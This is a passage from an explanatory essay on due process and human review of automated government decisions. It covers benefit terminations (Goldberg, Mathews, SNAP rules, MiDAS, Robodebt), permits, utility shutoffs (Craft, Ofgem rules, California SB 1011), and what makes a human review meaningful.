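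The majority's main reason was that ending aid during a dispute can deprive an eligible person of "the very means by which to live while he waits." It also makes the dispute harder to win, because someone looking for food and rent has little time to fight a welfare office. The justices thought written statements were a poor substitute for speaking, since many recipients could not write effectively and could not adjust a letter to what the decision-maker seemed to care about. They did not trust the caseworker to present the recipient's side, because the caseworker had usually gathered the facts against the recipient. An AI summary built from the caseworker's notes would have the same weakness.

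New York stopped payments to Juan DeJesus, one of the people who sued, because he refused counselling for drug addiction. He maintained that he did not use drugs. A computer could record such a refusal and apply the rule without error, yet still cut off someone to whom the rule did not apply. The city restored his payments the day after he filed his complaint, apparently without settling whether he used drugs.

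Under *Goldberg*, a welfare recipient must get timely notice with detailed reasons, a chance to give evidence orally and question adverse witnesses, and permission to bring a lawyer. The decision-maker must be impartial, have taken no part in the original determination, rely only on the rules and the evidence at the hearing, and state the reasons for the decision. The hearing can be informal. A state that keeps paying until the full hearing need not hold an earlier one.

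Justice Black objected in his dissent that the government would have to keep paying people whom its own officials believed ineligible, and that many of them would never be able to pay the money back. The majority acknowledged this cost but replied that a state could limit it by holding hearings promptly.

### *Mathews v. Eldridge* and its three factors

Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court declined to extend the same protection to disability benefits. The case concerned a worker whose benefits began in 1968, when he had chronic anxiety and a strained back. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and wrote to him that it had provisionally found him no longer disabled. He replied that he had arthritis of the spine and that the agency already had enough evidence. The agency stopped his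 benefits anyway, and he sued, arguing that he should have had a hearing first.

The majority decided the case by weighing three factors, which courts still use:

1. The private interest at stake, meaning what the person stands to lose.
2. The risk that the existing procedure will take it away wrongly, and how much an extra safeguard would reduce that risk.
3. The government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of the safeguard.

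On the first factor, disability benefits do not depend on financial need, so the majority thought a worker who lost them would probably be less desperate than a welfare recipient. It conceded that the hardship could still be significant, since a decision after a hearing came more than a year after the cut-off. On the second, it reasoned that disability decisions depend mostly on written medical reports and seldom on whether a witness is telling the truth. On the third, it expected most people to request a hearing if their payments continued in the meantime, so the cost of protecting people who were probably ineligible might come "out of the pockets of the deserving".

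Justice Brennan, dissenting, thought the assumption about need was speculative, and Eldridge's case supports that view. After the benefits stopped, a lender foreclosed on the family's home and their furniture was repossessed, so Eldridge, his wife and their children had to sleep in one bed.

The two sides also disagreed about the error rate. Among claimants who appealed after losing at reconsideration, 58.6% won. Officials eventually reversed 12.2% of all denials. About three-quarters of those reversals came at reconsideration, which had a median wait of two months, and excluding them lowers the rate to 3.3%. The 58.6% figure overstates the overall error rate because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. The 3.3% figure is probably too low because it counts everyone who gave up as correctly denied. The majority treated the figures as relevant but not decisive.

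The Court has since applied the factors to other services, including a city utility's shutoffs in *Memphis Light v. Craft* (1978).

### Applying the factors to an AI-recommended termination

Suppose a state's model compares food-assistance records with a wage database and recommends ending a household's benefit because a member seems to have started a job.

The private interest is close to the one in *Goldberg*, since only households in need qualify. The interest grows if a hearing takes months. This factor does not depend on whether a person or a machine made the recommendation.

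The risk of error depends on the model and the data. For example, a database may match an employment record to the wrong person, or the job it shows may have ended after a week. A hearing would easily reveal either mistake if the notice gave the employer's name and the dates of employment. If the notice gave only a high risk score, the household would have nothing specific to answer, and the hearing would be much less useful.

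The value of adding a human reviewer can be put in rough numbers. Take 10,000 recommended terminations a year, a review that costs $15, and a reviewer who catches half the errors:

| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Wrongful terminations prevented | Cost of each one prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 250 | $600 |
| 0.5% | 25 | $6,000 |

At the higher error rate, $600 per wrongful termination prevented is a modest price for keeping a family's food money, and leaving the review out would be hard to defend. At the lower rate, an agency can reasonably argue that the money would do more good elsewhere. But the cost depends equally on the reviewer. If the reviewer catches only one error in twenty, each wrongful termination prevented costs $6,000 even at the higher error rate. An agency can't weigh the second factor without knowing both the model's error rate and the share of errors the reviewer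 catches, and it should not assume that a reviewer finds errors just because the procedure includes a review.

A model's errors may fall mostly on one group, such as people with irregular wages or two surnames. A model that is wrong in 1% of cases overall could be wrong in 20% of theirs. The majority in *Mathews* wrote that procedural rules should reflect the risk of error in "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions." That is reasonable when errors are scattered, but a court that looked only at the average would miss errors concentrated in one group. An agency can avoid this by working out the second factor separately for each group that the model might treat differently.

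For disability benefits the same weighing would more often favour the agency, but *Mathews* does not give agencies permission to automate. In the procedure the majority upheld, a physician and a trained evaluator assessed each worker, and a federal examiner checked their conclusion. The worker could have a representative read the whole file and could answer the provisional finding before payments stopped. Both cases establish that a person must have a fair chance to answer the case against them. Neither holds that a human must decide, because nobody was proposing anything else. In practice, that fair chance is much easier to provide if a human with power over the result is listening.

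### Who may decide a food-assistance claim

US food assistance has one of the clearest rules reserving decisions to people. States run the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income households buy food, under federal rules. The regulation, published online in eCFR's *Program administration and personnel requirements*, requires a state to use merit staff, meaning public employees it hired under a merit system, to certify applicants. With some listed exceptions, volunteers and other people who don't work for the state agency may not interview or certify applicants. USDA's *Core Requirements* adds that the merit worker must offer an interview before deciding.

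The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Use of Nonmerit Personnel in SNAP Administration* (2024) traces its guidance to states that had used private contractors in certification. Too many people handled each case, and many of the contractors' staff did not know the programme well enough, which led to large federal losses and harmed many households. Congress and the department did not write this rule with AI in mind, but handing the same work to software could plausibly repeat both problems.

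Under the guidance, a contractor's employee may scan documents, run a data match, and tell a caller why the agency denied the case. They may not enter anything in a field that could affect eligibility or the benefit amount, or send the notice that an applicant missed an interview. Contractors are therefore barred from some steps that look clerical but can lead to a refusal.

The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2025) sets different rules for simple bots and AI. A state only has to notify the service before using a bot for a purpose the memo lists, but it needs approval before using AI or software that flags cases for extra review. Its request must explain how it will limit bias, what will change for merit staff, how it will audit individual actions when someone appeals, and how it will keep checking accuracy.

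Most of the listed bots do not make adverse decisions. In Georgia, a bot fills in some renewal applications and flags mismatches, but a merit worker renews the benefit. In Illinois, Kentucky and New Mexico, software processes a household's periodic report by itself if nothing has changed, so the household keeps its benefit without waiting for a worker. If something has changed or is missing, the software passes the report to a merit worker, so a person handles any case in which the household might lose money.

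Texas has gone further, with a bot that compares death records from the state's vital statistics office and the Social Security Administration with the benefit system. If it finds a perfect match for a person who lives alone, it updates the case and sends a notice of adverse action. Under the four premises, this is a fairly good candidate for automation, because death is a matter of record and a dead person no longer needs food benefits. But the same premises weigh against automation in the occasional case where a living person has been recorded as dead. That person is told their benefit is ending, though no official has considered the decision, and has to prove they are alive. A phone call from a merit worker before the notice went out would take little staff time, since the cases are few and the mistake is easy to spot.

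The rule may also be loosened. In May 2026 the USDA Food and Nutrition Service told states in *Merit Personnel and Waivers* (2026) that it was reviewing the merit requirement in light of new guidance from the federal personnel office. Meanwhile, states may apply to test the use of other staff in certification work. Contractors are still human, so this does not authorise a machine to decide. But removing the merit requirement would remove a legal obstacle for states that want to automate refusals, because that requirement is in a statute and a regulation, while the need for approval before using AI is in a memo that says it lacks the force of law.

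### What happened in Michigan and Australia

People who argue that humans should make benefit decisions usually cite two large failures. Both involved mostly fixed rules rather than machine learning, so the US memorandum's definition of AI might well have excluded them even if the memorandum had bound the agencies concerned.

Michigan's unemployment agency started using MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013. The system checked for mismatches between what claimants and employers had reported, then sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account the person had stopped checking after finding work. If no answer came within about ten days, the system could find the person guilty of fraud, demand the benefits back and add a penalty of up to four times that amount. The agency then took money from the person's wages and tax refunds.

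Employees no longer checked whether the mismatch had an innocent explanation. Fraud requires intent to deceive, and a difference between two wage figures is poor evidence of intent. The agency stopped these automatic findings in August 2015 and later reviewed its cases. About 85% of the 40,195 cases that the system had decided alone were wrong. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that claimants could seek damages from the state for violating their right to due process.

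The same review found that employees had taken some part in another 22,589 fraud findings, and that about 44% of those were also wrong. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap in error rates does not measure exactly what the employees contributed. Still, it suggests that human involvement removed many errors but left far too many in place. An official who starts from a fraud accusation and a missing reply may well confirm the accusation.

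Australia's Robodebt scheme, which the government ran at full scale from 2016, looked for people who had been overpaid benefits. It took a person's yearly income from the tax office and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, although the benefit depended on what they had earned in each fortnight. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claimed benefits while out of work for the other half had a yearly income of A$26,000. Averaging assigned them A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which they had earned nothing, so the scheme calculated a debt they did not owe.

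Before Robodebt, staff who found a mismatch typically checked it with the employer or asked for payslips. The scheme left that work to recipients, some of whom had to find payslips from years earlier. In 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based only on averaged income was not valid. When the court approved a settlement in 2021, the judge said the government had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion in debts from about 433,000 people. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in 2023 that the scheme was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

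Both cases support the premise about scale. They also support the premise about late appeals, because the agencies collected money for years before any court stopped them. They support the need for a human less directly, because Robodebt's basic fault was an unlawful method. An official ordered to accept averaged income would have approved the same debts, only more slowly. The older procedure protected people by requiring evidence of their income in the relevant fortnight before the agency demanded money. A reserved decision needs a similar duty as well as an official to carry it out.

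### Permits: measurable rules and discretion

A permit office makes two kinds of decision, often on the same application. It decides whether the proposal meets a measurable rule, such as a requirement that a house stand at least five feet from the side boundary. It also decides whether to use discretion, a legal power to choose between results, for example by allowing four feet because the plot is an odd shape.

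Software can do much of the measuring, and cities are adopting CivCheck, the plan-checking tool that Seattle tested, for that purpose. Route Fifty's *Cities turn to AI to speed housing permitting* (2026) reports that CivCheck's makers are working with more than 20 cities, some in pilots and some in full use. Cyrus Symoom, who co-leads the company that bought the tool, described it as a fact-checker that does not take over the human decision on a permit. Although this is a vendor's description, it draws the line between the software's role and the human's in roughly the right place.

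Even so, a refusal under a measurable rule may involve discretion that is easy to miss. If an official can waive the five-foot rule, refusing the four-foot house means both finding that it breaks the rule and choosing not to waive it. Automating the refusal automates both the finding and the choice. Seattle's staff made the choice about a waiver themselves when they dropped the survey requirement for the basement project that CivCheck had flagged.

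If no one has the power to waive a requirement, the case for reserving refusals for a human is much weaker. An applicant who has uploaded the wrong form gains nothing by waiting a month for an official to confirm it. An instant automatic answer is better, as long as the applicant can correct the form without losing their place in the queue and can reach a person if the software has misread it.

Immigration permits depend much more on discretion. To study in Canada, a foreign student needs a letter of acceptance from a school, which software can check. The officer must also believe that the student will leave when the permit expires. Nobody can measure that, but a model can estimate it from what earlier students did. Using that estimate means judging this student by the conduct of people from the same country or with the same savings. Officers also generalise, sometimes worse than a model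 does, but they can at least take account of a sick parent at home or a job offer that no earlier student had.

The harm from a mistake also differs. A builder whose plans are rejected can usually redraw them, but a student wrongly refused an immigration permit may lose their university place before any review, and the refusal can count against later applications. All four premises give a stronger reason to require a human decision-maker for refusing an immigration permit than for refusing a building permit.

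### City rules against automated final decisions

Some US cities have begun to reserve certain decisions for people in their AI policies, though the scope of these rules differs considerably. The City of San Francisco's *San Francisco Generative AI Guidelines* (2025) allow generative AI to support decisions about services, enforcement or eligibility, but never to make final decisions that affect individuals. That rule would cover permit decisions, but because the guidelines concern generative tools, it would not clearly cover a permit system that runs on fixed rules or a statistical score. The City of Santa Cruz instructs employees not to use AI to make "impactful decisions".

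The policy in City of Culver City's *Culver City and Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), in force since 13 March 2026, prohibits fully automated decisions that lack meaningful human oversight and substantially affect individuals. It covers all types of AI but doesn't mention permits, so staff have to decide whether refusing a home extension substantially affects the owner, as it surely does in most cases. Employees who break the policy can lose their jobs, but the city will not discipline anyone for an AI tool's inaccuracies if they used it in good faith and followed the rules and their training. This is fair to employees, but it also means that someone who accepts a wrong refusal without much thought faces little risk of discipline if they followed the procedure.

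The *Model Municipal Ordinance*, a draft law that a town could adopt, bars AI from making final decisions on enforcement, benefits, permits or other matters affecting residents without meaningful human review. Employees must review the output before acting on it, use independent judgement and keep the authority to override it. The town's governing body can authorise an exception, but only through a public approval process. That seems sensible, because residents can see the exception and object before it takes effect.

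The draft's ban applies to approvals as well as refusals. Unless the council made an exception, an official would have to review every routine fence permit that the software marked for approval. In Europe, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation also restricts solely automated decisions that have significant effects, whether they are approvals or refusals.

### Letting the machine approve but not refuse

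Many agencies prefer a rule that lets software approve applications but leaves refusals to a human. The food-assistance bots in Illinois and New Mexico and DWP's system for benefit advances work roughly this way. Canada's immigration department has described a similar arrangement for visitor visas, in which software can find a routine applicant eligible but an officer makes every refusal.

Under the rule, people with simple cases get their answer quickly, officials have more time for hard cases, and nobody loses anything because of a machine's decision alone. The rule also follows from the premises, since a correct approval does no harm and gives the applicant nothing to appeal.

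Automatic approval works worst where a wrong approval hurts someone other than the applicant. Suppose a city lets software approve permits for raised decks and receives 2,000 applications a year, 5% of them for designs with a structural fault. If the software catches 87% of the faults, the rate at which CivCheck found the missing items it was set up to look for in Seattle, it would catch 87 of the 100 faulty designs and approve the other 13. The owners of those decks will not complain, because they got their permits, but a guest could be hurt if one collapses. An inspector may find the fault during construction, but that is another human check, and the city should not count on it while cutting the first one.

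A wrong approval can also harm neighbours. It may let a building block their light or drain water onto their land, and they may not hear of it until the concrete is in place. The arguments about appeals that come too late therefore apply to approvals too. Where a mistake could injure a third party or cause them a loss, an official should decide both approvals and refusals, or the agency should limit automatic approval to work that could not do such harm.

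Taxpayers mostly bear the cost of a wrongly approved benefit, though other claimants may share it if the budget is fixed. For a small payment, a faster decision is usually worth that cost. But agencies often try to recover overpayments, as the disability programme in *Mathews* could in some circumstances, and a family that has already spent the money in good faith then faces a debt. Approving a benefit and later demanding repayment only postpones the adverse decision, so the demand should go to a human, as a refusal would.

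The rule can also bias officials toward refusing applications. If software immediately approves 90% of applications, the official who handles the remaining 10% knows that it approved none of them. Other agencies could cheaply copy DWP's blinding and control cases to limit this bias. They would also need to monitor who ends up in the slower queue, because one group may wait weeks for decisions that another gets in seconds, even if both groups end up with the same approval rate.

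Finally, an agency has to define refusal broadly enough to include partial refusals, such as a lower benefit than the person claimed, a permit for one year when they asked for three, or an approval with an expensive condition. The definition should also cover a file that stays in the queue until the applicant gives up. If only an outright "no" needs a human, software can still deny most of what the applicant asked for. A better test is whether the person got everything they requested within the normal time. If they didn't, an official should have made that decision.

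## Human review before a utility shutoff

Utilities cut off supply when a customer owes money or when the supply has become dangerous, as when a power line falls or a gas pipe breaks. Debt builds up over weeks, and for a household that uses $120 of electricity a month, waiting another day adds about $4. A fallen line can start a fire within seconds, so equipment has to cut the power before anyone could approve it. A law requiring human approval for every shutoff would therefore make fallen lines more dangerous, but if the law exempted every automatic shutoff, a utility could disconnect people for debt without anyone checking that they owed it.

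### *Memphis Light v. Craft*

The main US ruling on shutoffs for non-payment is the Supreme Court's *Memphis Light, Gas & Water Division v. Craft* (1978). Willie and Mary Craft had bought a house in Memphis that used to be a duplex and still had two sets of gas and electric meters, so the city's utility sent them two bills a month. They hired a contractor to combine the meters, but the work was not done properly and the second bills kept coming. The utility cut off their service five times in about a year. Mary Craft missed work several times to go to its offices, where nobody gave her a satisfactory explanation or told her whom to see next.

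In its final notices, the utility told the Crafts to pay by a certain date or lose service, but not how to dispute a bill. It handled 33,000 complaints about high bills in 1973, yet one of its officers conceded that it had never sent customers a description of how it resolved such complaints.

Under Tennessee law, a utility could cut off service only for good cause, and not over a bill that the customer genuinely disputed. The majority held that this gave customers a property interest, which the Fourteenth Amendment protects, and then applied the three factors from *Mathews*. Losing water or heating even briefly can threaten health. The risk of a wrongful shutoff was "not insubstantial", given utilities' "necessary reliance on computers". The Court cited a finding that 16% of the complaints New York's regulator investigated had led to an adjustment in the customer's favour. That figure overstates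 the error rate for all bills, since people mostly complain about bills that look wrong. The utility already waited at least 30 days between sending a bill and cutting service, so it could fit in a meeting without much delay.

Before cutting off service, a public utility must therefore tell customers how, where, when and with whom they can contest a bill. It must also let them complain to a designated employee who has the authority to correct the bill. The meeting can be informal, and the utility may still cut service if it concludes that the customer owes the money. A chatbot that explains the balance would probably not satisfy the ruling, nor would a call-centre agent who can only read out what is on the screen.

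Justice Stevens, dissenting with two colleagues, thought customers could work out for themselves how to complain. The notice gave a phone number, and the 30 or 40 employees who answered it could each delay a shutoff by three days. Customers could also pay the bill and claim a refund. He believed Mary Craft had met staff with enough authority and failed to persuade them. He also believed the second bills were mostly for energy the family had used. He may have been right about the bills, but his refund argument is weak because many people facing a shutoff can't afford to pay money they don't owe.

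*Craft* gives only partial protection against an AI-informed shutoff. The Fourteenth Amendment restrains governments, and the Memphis utility, a division of the city, had dropped its argument that its shutoffs were not acts of the state. The ruling covers a private company only if it acts for the state, so most customers of private utilities depend on regulators for protection. Even at a public utility, the required review starts only when a customer complains, and it covers only whether the bill is correct. A household that owes the full amount therefore cannot use the review to contest a shutoff on medical grounds, even if someone there depends on a ventilator.

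### What a visit could catch

In Memphis in the 1970s, the meter reader sent to cut off a customer's electricity could decide to leave it on. According to the trial court, the reader did so if the customer showed a receipt, promised that payment was in the mail, or explained that they hadn't paid because of illness. This worked as human review of a computer's output, though nobody had designed it that way, because an employee at the door could override the billing system's order.

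A utility can shut off power remotely through a smart meter, so no one visits the home first unless a rule requires it. Ohio long required a mailed notice and then personal notice on the day of the shutoff. Kowalski reports in *Ohio advocates say there's still a need to knock on doors* that the state's regulator waived the visit for two utilities with smart meters, beginning with an AEP Ohio pilot in 2015. A legal aid lawyer told her about an earlier case in which a visiting AEP worker discovered that the customer was a tenant who had never received the notice, and the tenant kept the power. Barely a quarter of AEP's automated warning calls reached a live person.

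The pilot area had 11% of AEP's residential customers in 2016 but nearly 30% of its disconnections, so households there lost power at more than three times the rate of those elsewhere. Poverty may explain some of that gap, because the utility did not choose the area at random. A comparison over time gives some support to the view that remote switching contributes. AEP's share of disconnections among the state's reporting private utilities rose from about a third before remote shutoffs to nearly two-thirds in 2020–21, although the later period followed a pandemic ban on shutoffs and was not typical. The company replied that unpaid bills, not meters, cause disconnections. That is true of each case, but a utility can afford to carry out many more shutoffs when it does not have to send a technician.

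Visits have costs too. AEP said they expose its workers to threats and dangerous animals, and customers as a whole pay for the staff.

### Current rules on remote disconnection

Ofgem, Great Britain's energy regulator, allows a supplier to recover a debt by remotely switching a smart meter to prepayment mode without the customer's permission. The supplier doesn't disconnect anyone directly, but the power stops when the credit runs out. Under rules in force since November 2023, the supplier must still try to contact the customer at least ten times and make a welfare visit before switching the meter, according to Enlit, an energy trade publication. The supplier may not make the switch if the household needs a continuous supply for health reasons, or includes a child under two, a terminally ill person, or someone aged 75 or over without support.

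The lead employee at the visit must wear a camera or audio recorder, and the supplier must give the household £30 of credit or an equivalent period without disconnection, according to Ofgem's *New prepayment meter rules extend protections for vulnerable people*. If a supplier switches a protected household to prepayment without following the rules, Ofgem (2024) expects the supplier to restore an ordinary credit meter within 24 hours and pay compensation.

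The regulator tightened these rules after press reports of abuse. Ofgem's *Market compliance review* (2026) found that suppliers had wrongly imposed prepayment on 1,925 of more than 150,000 accounts, or about 1.3%. The rate across the whole market could be higher, because the review left out three suppliers that Ofgem was investigating separately. Most of the mistakes came from human error or poor checking, such as agents ignoring company procedure. Some suppliers did not automatically exclude customers whose records showed that they depended on electricity for medical reasons, though other checks usually caught these cases. Others failed to record a vulnerability when a customer reported it.

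These findings support using both software and people. If a record already shows a medical need, a fixed rule that blocks the shutoff is more reliable than an employee who has to notice it. But a rule cannot act on a need that nobody recorded. To find those needs, a utility has to talk to the household or visit it.

California requires a visit before disconnection only for customers already identified as vulnerable. In 2010 its regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), told utilities to send someone who could collect payment before disconnecting customers on life support or in Medical Baseline, a programme for people whose health requires extra energy. The CPUC put off deciding whether to set a uniform procedure for remote disconnections (Goodson, 2010). *Electric Rule No. 11* (2023) of PG&E, the state's largest electricity company, still requires visits to those two groups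 and to certain customers who have certified their own need.

According to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), state law bars utilities from disconnecting customers for non-payment in certain medical circumstances. PG&E has filed rules that restrict disconnections when it forecasts severe temperatures within the next 72 hours. The CPUC's *Decision Addressing Requirements of Senate Bill 1142 and Extreme Heat Disconnections Protections* (2025) required utilities to propose new heat thresholds and put them into effect by 1 May 2026. It also requires the four largest utilities to reconnect customers who join a payment plan after their first disconnection, within 24 hours if the utility can do so remotely. The commission refused to make this right unlimited, reasoning that disconnection would then serve no purpose and that other customers, many of them also struggling, would bear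 the unpaid debts.

Fast reconnection is valuable, but it helps only after the harm has begun. Twenty-four hours without power is an inconvenience for most households, but it could be fatal for someone whose breathing machine has a four-hour battery.

Wisconsin regulates utilities' internal shutoff procedures as well as the shutoffs themselves. Under the Wisconsin Legislature's *PSC 134.0624*, a gas utility that disconnects occupied homes in winter must get the regulator's approval for its written procedures and staff training materials, review the procedures every year, and keep a written record of each required visit. The rule dates from 1984 and does not mention AI, but a utility that added a ranking model to those procedures would apparently have to show them to the regulator first.

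### A meter error and a ventilator

Suppose an electric utility replaces a household's meter, and a wrong setting in the billing system doubles every reading. The household uses 600 kilowatt-hours a month at 20 cents each, so it should be billed $120, but it is billed $240. It keeps paying $120. After four months it appears to owe $480, though it owes nothing. A man in the house uses a ventilator when he sleeps. His daughter told the call centre this in the spring, but the agent's AI-written call summary left it out.

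A model then ranks overdue accounts by the probability that the customer won't pay. This account lands near the top of the list for remote disconnection because it shows four part-payments in a row, a growing balance and several unanswered calls. The prediction is probably correct, because the household is unlikely to pay $480 that it doesn't owe. If the utility tested the model by checking whether flagged customers later paid, this case would count as a success. A reviewer still needs to check whether the debt is real and whether a shutoff could kill someone, because the model predicts only nonpayment.

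| What the reviewer must see | What it reveals here |
|---|---|
| Two years of readings, with the dates of meter changes | Recorded use doubled when the utility replaced the meter |
| Payments set against earlier bills | The household has paid its normal amount every month |
| Call recordings or full notes, not just the summary | Someone at the address uses a ventilator |
| A log of which contacts reached a person | The automated warnings reached nobody |

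The reviewer must also have the authority to act on this information by marking the bill as disputed, ordering a meter test, sending someone to the house and correcting the balance. Most urgently, the reviewer must be able to stop the command to the switch. A hold entered in the billing system at nine in the morning won't prevent a shutoff at ten if the switching system only collects holds overnight. The safest design requires the reviewer to approve each disconnection, so an account nobody has looked at stays connected. If the power has already gone off by mistake, the same employee should be able to restore it at once, without waiting for a payment.

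Human review would not need a large staff if it came just before disconnection. Vermont utilities send about fifty notices for every disconnection. Spending 15 minutes on each notice would take about 75 employees a full year, while spending 15 minutes on each disconnection would take one employee about a year and a half. The second figure would be somewhat higher in practice, because reviewers would also look at accounts they then decided not to disconnect, but even twice as much work would be modest for a whole state.

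A desk review would probably find the meter error, but it would find the ventilator only if the utility had kept the recording and the reviewer listened to it. A visit is the better safeguard for medical needs. Under PG&E's rule this household might not get one, because nobody had registered the man's condition. The British rules require a welfare visit whether or not the supplier knows of a medical need, so an employee would have a good chance of finding the ventilator. The British approach costs more, but it protects people like this man, whose shutoff is so dangerous because his medical need is not on record.

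If the utility were publicly run, *Craft* would entitle the household to a notice explaining how to dispute the bill and a meeting with someone who could correct it. That would be enough if the daughter read the notice and called, but the family may not realise that the meter is wrong, and someone seriously ill may not open the post.

### California's SB 1011 and emergency shutoffs

Requiring an employee to approve each shutoff would be a mistake for equipment that responds to emergencies. An automatic recloser is a switch that cuts the current on a power line when it detects a fault, such as a branch touching the wire, and restores the power if the fault clears. Gas utilities have valves that close automatically when pressure changes suddenly or a sensor detects an earthquake.

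California Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 1011 on 10 February 2026, after the state Assembly had held up his similar bill the year before, according to DiFeliciantonio (2026), in *California lawmaker is trying again on AI in infrastructure*. Unions representing utility workers and engineers sponsored the bill. McNerney argued that unchecked AI could cause equipment failures and outages for thousands of residents, and he also wanted to protect jobs.

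The bill as introduced covered automated decision systems, whether or not they used AI, and classed those that isolate faults, switch circuits or adjust gas flow as high-risk. A person would have had to approve every high-risk output, and no high-risk system could have acted on its own. Utilities would also have had to run each high-risk system in test mode for 18 months, or another period set by the regulator. CalMatters' *SB 1011* (2026) adds that utilities would have had 24 hours to report any incident in which a high-risk system helped cause an outage affecting more than 500 customers.

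Committee staff objected in the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' *SB 1011* (2026) that the bill would cover reclosers, automatic gas valves and the control systems that monitor the grid. The bill did not make clear whether it applied to equipment already in use, so utilities might have had to put working safety devices into test mode. Staff warned that it could block technology meant to prevent injuries and fires. These devices were arguably exempt because the definition covered only systems that assist or replace human discretion, and nobody uses discretion in the split second after a fault. But the high-risk list included fault isolation, so a cautious utility would have been unwise to rely on that argument.

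The Senate amended the bill twice:

| Version | What would need human review and approval | Safeguards for the review |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced, 10 February | Every output of a high-risk automated system | Staff able to override; a licensed engineer for engineering decisions |
| Amended, 22 April | AI that acts without a built-in approval step, recommendations that take effect automatically, and acts that could foreseeably cause injury or an outage | Expertise, information, time, authority to refuse, and no pressure that makes refusing impractical |
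| Amended, 18 May | AI uses that are high-risk, safety-sensitive or have a material operational impact | Enough staff for meaningful review |

The April version also narrowed the bill from automated systems in general to AI models and required the CPUC to write the detailed standards by 1 January 2028. The California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1011* (2026) lists that version's conditions for reviewers, including protection from any "adverse consequence" for rejecting an output. The May text in GovBuddy's *SB 1011* (2026) drops those conditions and the detailed list of AI needing approval.

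The May changes let the CPUC treat a gas valve differently from a maintenance plan, but they included no exception for either. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 1011* (2026) suggests that the CPUC might have to assess uses case by case so that human review does not interfere with AI used for safety. The California Chamber of Commerce still opposed the bill because it thought the definition of an AI model would cover decades-old grid software. Other opponents doubted that the CPUC was equipped to regulate AI at all.

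The bill passed three committees, but on 28 May the Senate moved it to the inactive file at McNerney's request, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1011* (2026). This took it off the list of bills awaiting a vote without defeating it. GovBuddy showed no later action when it last verified the entry on 13 July. Because the bill belongs to the 2025–26 session, McNerney would very likely need to introduce a new one to try again.

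None of the three versions of the bill mentioned disconnection for non-payment. A regulator could have decided that a model for ranking overdue accounts was high-risk under the May text, but the legislature focused on the control of physical equipment such as switches and valves. Even if the bill had passed, it might not have helped the household with the faulty meter.

### The exception for automatic safety mechanisms

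The federal memorandum M-25-21 deals with the recloser problem in a footnote. Vought explains that an AI safety mechanism may have to act immediately to prevent harm, in which case it would not be practicable to require human approval first. The agency must still decide what oversight and accountability are appropriate. The mechanism remains in the high-impact tier, so the tier's other safeguards still apply. A similar sentence in SB 1011 would have answered much of the staff's objection.

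For a gas valve, that oversight has to come before and after the valve closes. Beforehand, an engineer can approve the pressure at which it closes and test that setting on past readings. Afterwards, staff can check each closure and change the setting if the valve has been cutting off homes for no reason.

The exception to human review should depend on how much harm a delay would do, not on whether a utility calls the system a safety mechanism. Some safety shutoffs leave time for a person to decide. If a model forecasts high winds for tomorrow and recommends turning off a line to prevent a wildfire, an official has hours to consider the fire risk, the hospitals on the line and the people at home on ventilators. A human should make that decision, even though a recloser on the same line must be able to operate without human approval.

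## What makes human review meaningful

Requiring an official to approve a benefit termination or planned shutoff protects the person affected only if the official could realistically overrule the AI system. For the review to be meaningful, the official needs the authority to change the result, access to the underlying evidence, the competence to judge it, and enough time. A review that lacks any one of these can fail.

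### How a review fails when one condition is missing

Suppose a model recommends ending a family's food benefit because a wage database shows a new job. The caseworker has the whole file, ten years' experience and enough time to review the case, and she sees that the wages belong to someone else with the same name. But the software only lets her confirm the recommendation or send it to a supervisor, and her manager counts every case she sends up against her. After a few reprimands, she starts confirming. She lacks the authority to override the output and the confidence that nobody will penalise her for doing so. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, advised in 2019 that reviewers need both, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019).

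Reviewers need the original evidence, not just an AI summary of it. A plan reviewer may have the power to refuse a house extension, know the building code well and have an hour for the job, yet see only a table of dimensions that AI has read from the drawings. If the drawing shows the house three feet from the boundary, which is too close, but the table says an acceptable five, he will approve the extension however long he studies the table. Likewise, a benefits officer needs the payslip itself. Reviewers also need any information the affected person adds, and the ICO has cited European guidelines that require reviewers to assess it with the rest of the evidence.

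A competent reviewer understands what the system's output means as well as the programme's rules. Suppose a fraud officer can decide freely, sees every document and has half an hour per claim, but reads a score of 95 as a 95% chance of fraud. The score actually means that the claim scored higher than 95% of others, and only 6 in 100 claims with that score are fraudulent. Because she greatly overestimates the chance of fraud from the start, she takes an unexplained bank transfer as proof.

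Finally, an official may have the power, the documents and the training, but also 210 files to finish in a seven-hour day. That is 420 minutes, or two minutes a file without a break. Checking even a simple benefit file might take ten times as long:

| Step | Assumed minutes |
|---|---|
| Read the claim and the reason for the flag | 2 |
| Match the identity documents to the claimant | 3 |
| Compare the wage record with payslips for the same weeks | 6 |
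| Check who lives in the household, and since when | 5 |
| Decide and write down the reasons | 4 |
| Total | 20 |

These times assume that every document is already in the file, so a call to an employer would add to them. At 20 minutes each, the official could finish 21 files a day, and the agency would need ten officials to review all 210. A quota of 210 files per official allows two minutes for each, which is enough for only the first step. The official might notice a blank page, but not that the job in the wage record ended after a week. A manager who sets that quota has in effect decided that the machine's result will stand in nearly every case.

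Meeting all four conditions lets a reviewer disagree with the machine, but automation bias can still lead reviewers with plenty of power and time to defer to it.

### GDPR Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

In EU law, the quality of a human review can determine whether a decision counts as automated. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In practice, this bans such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. An agency can also avoid the ban by having an official review the system's output before it takes effect, which gives the agency a motive to describe a mere signature as a review.

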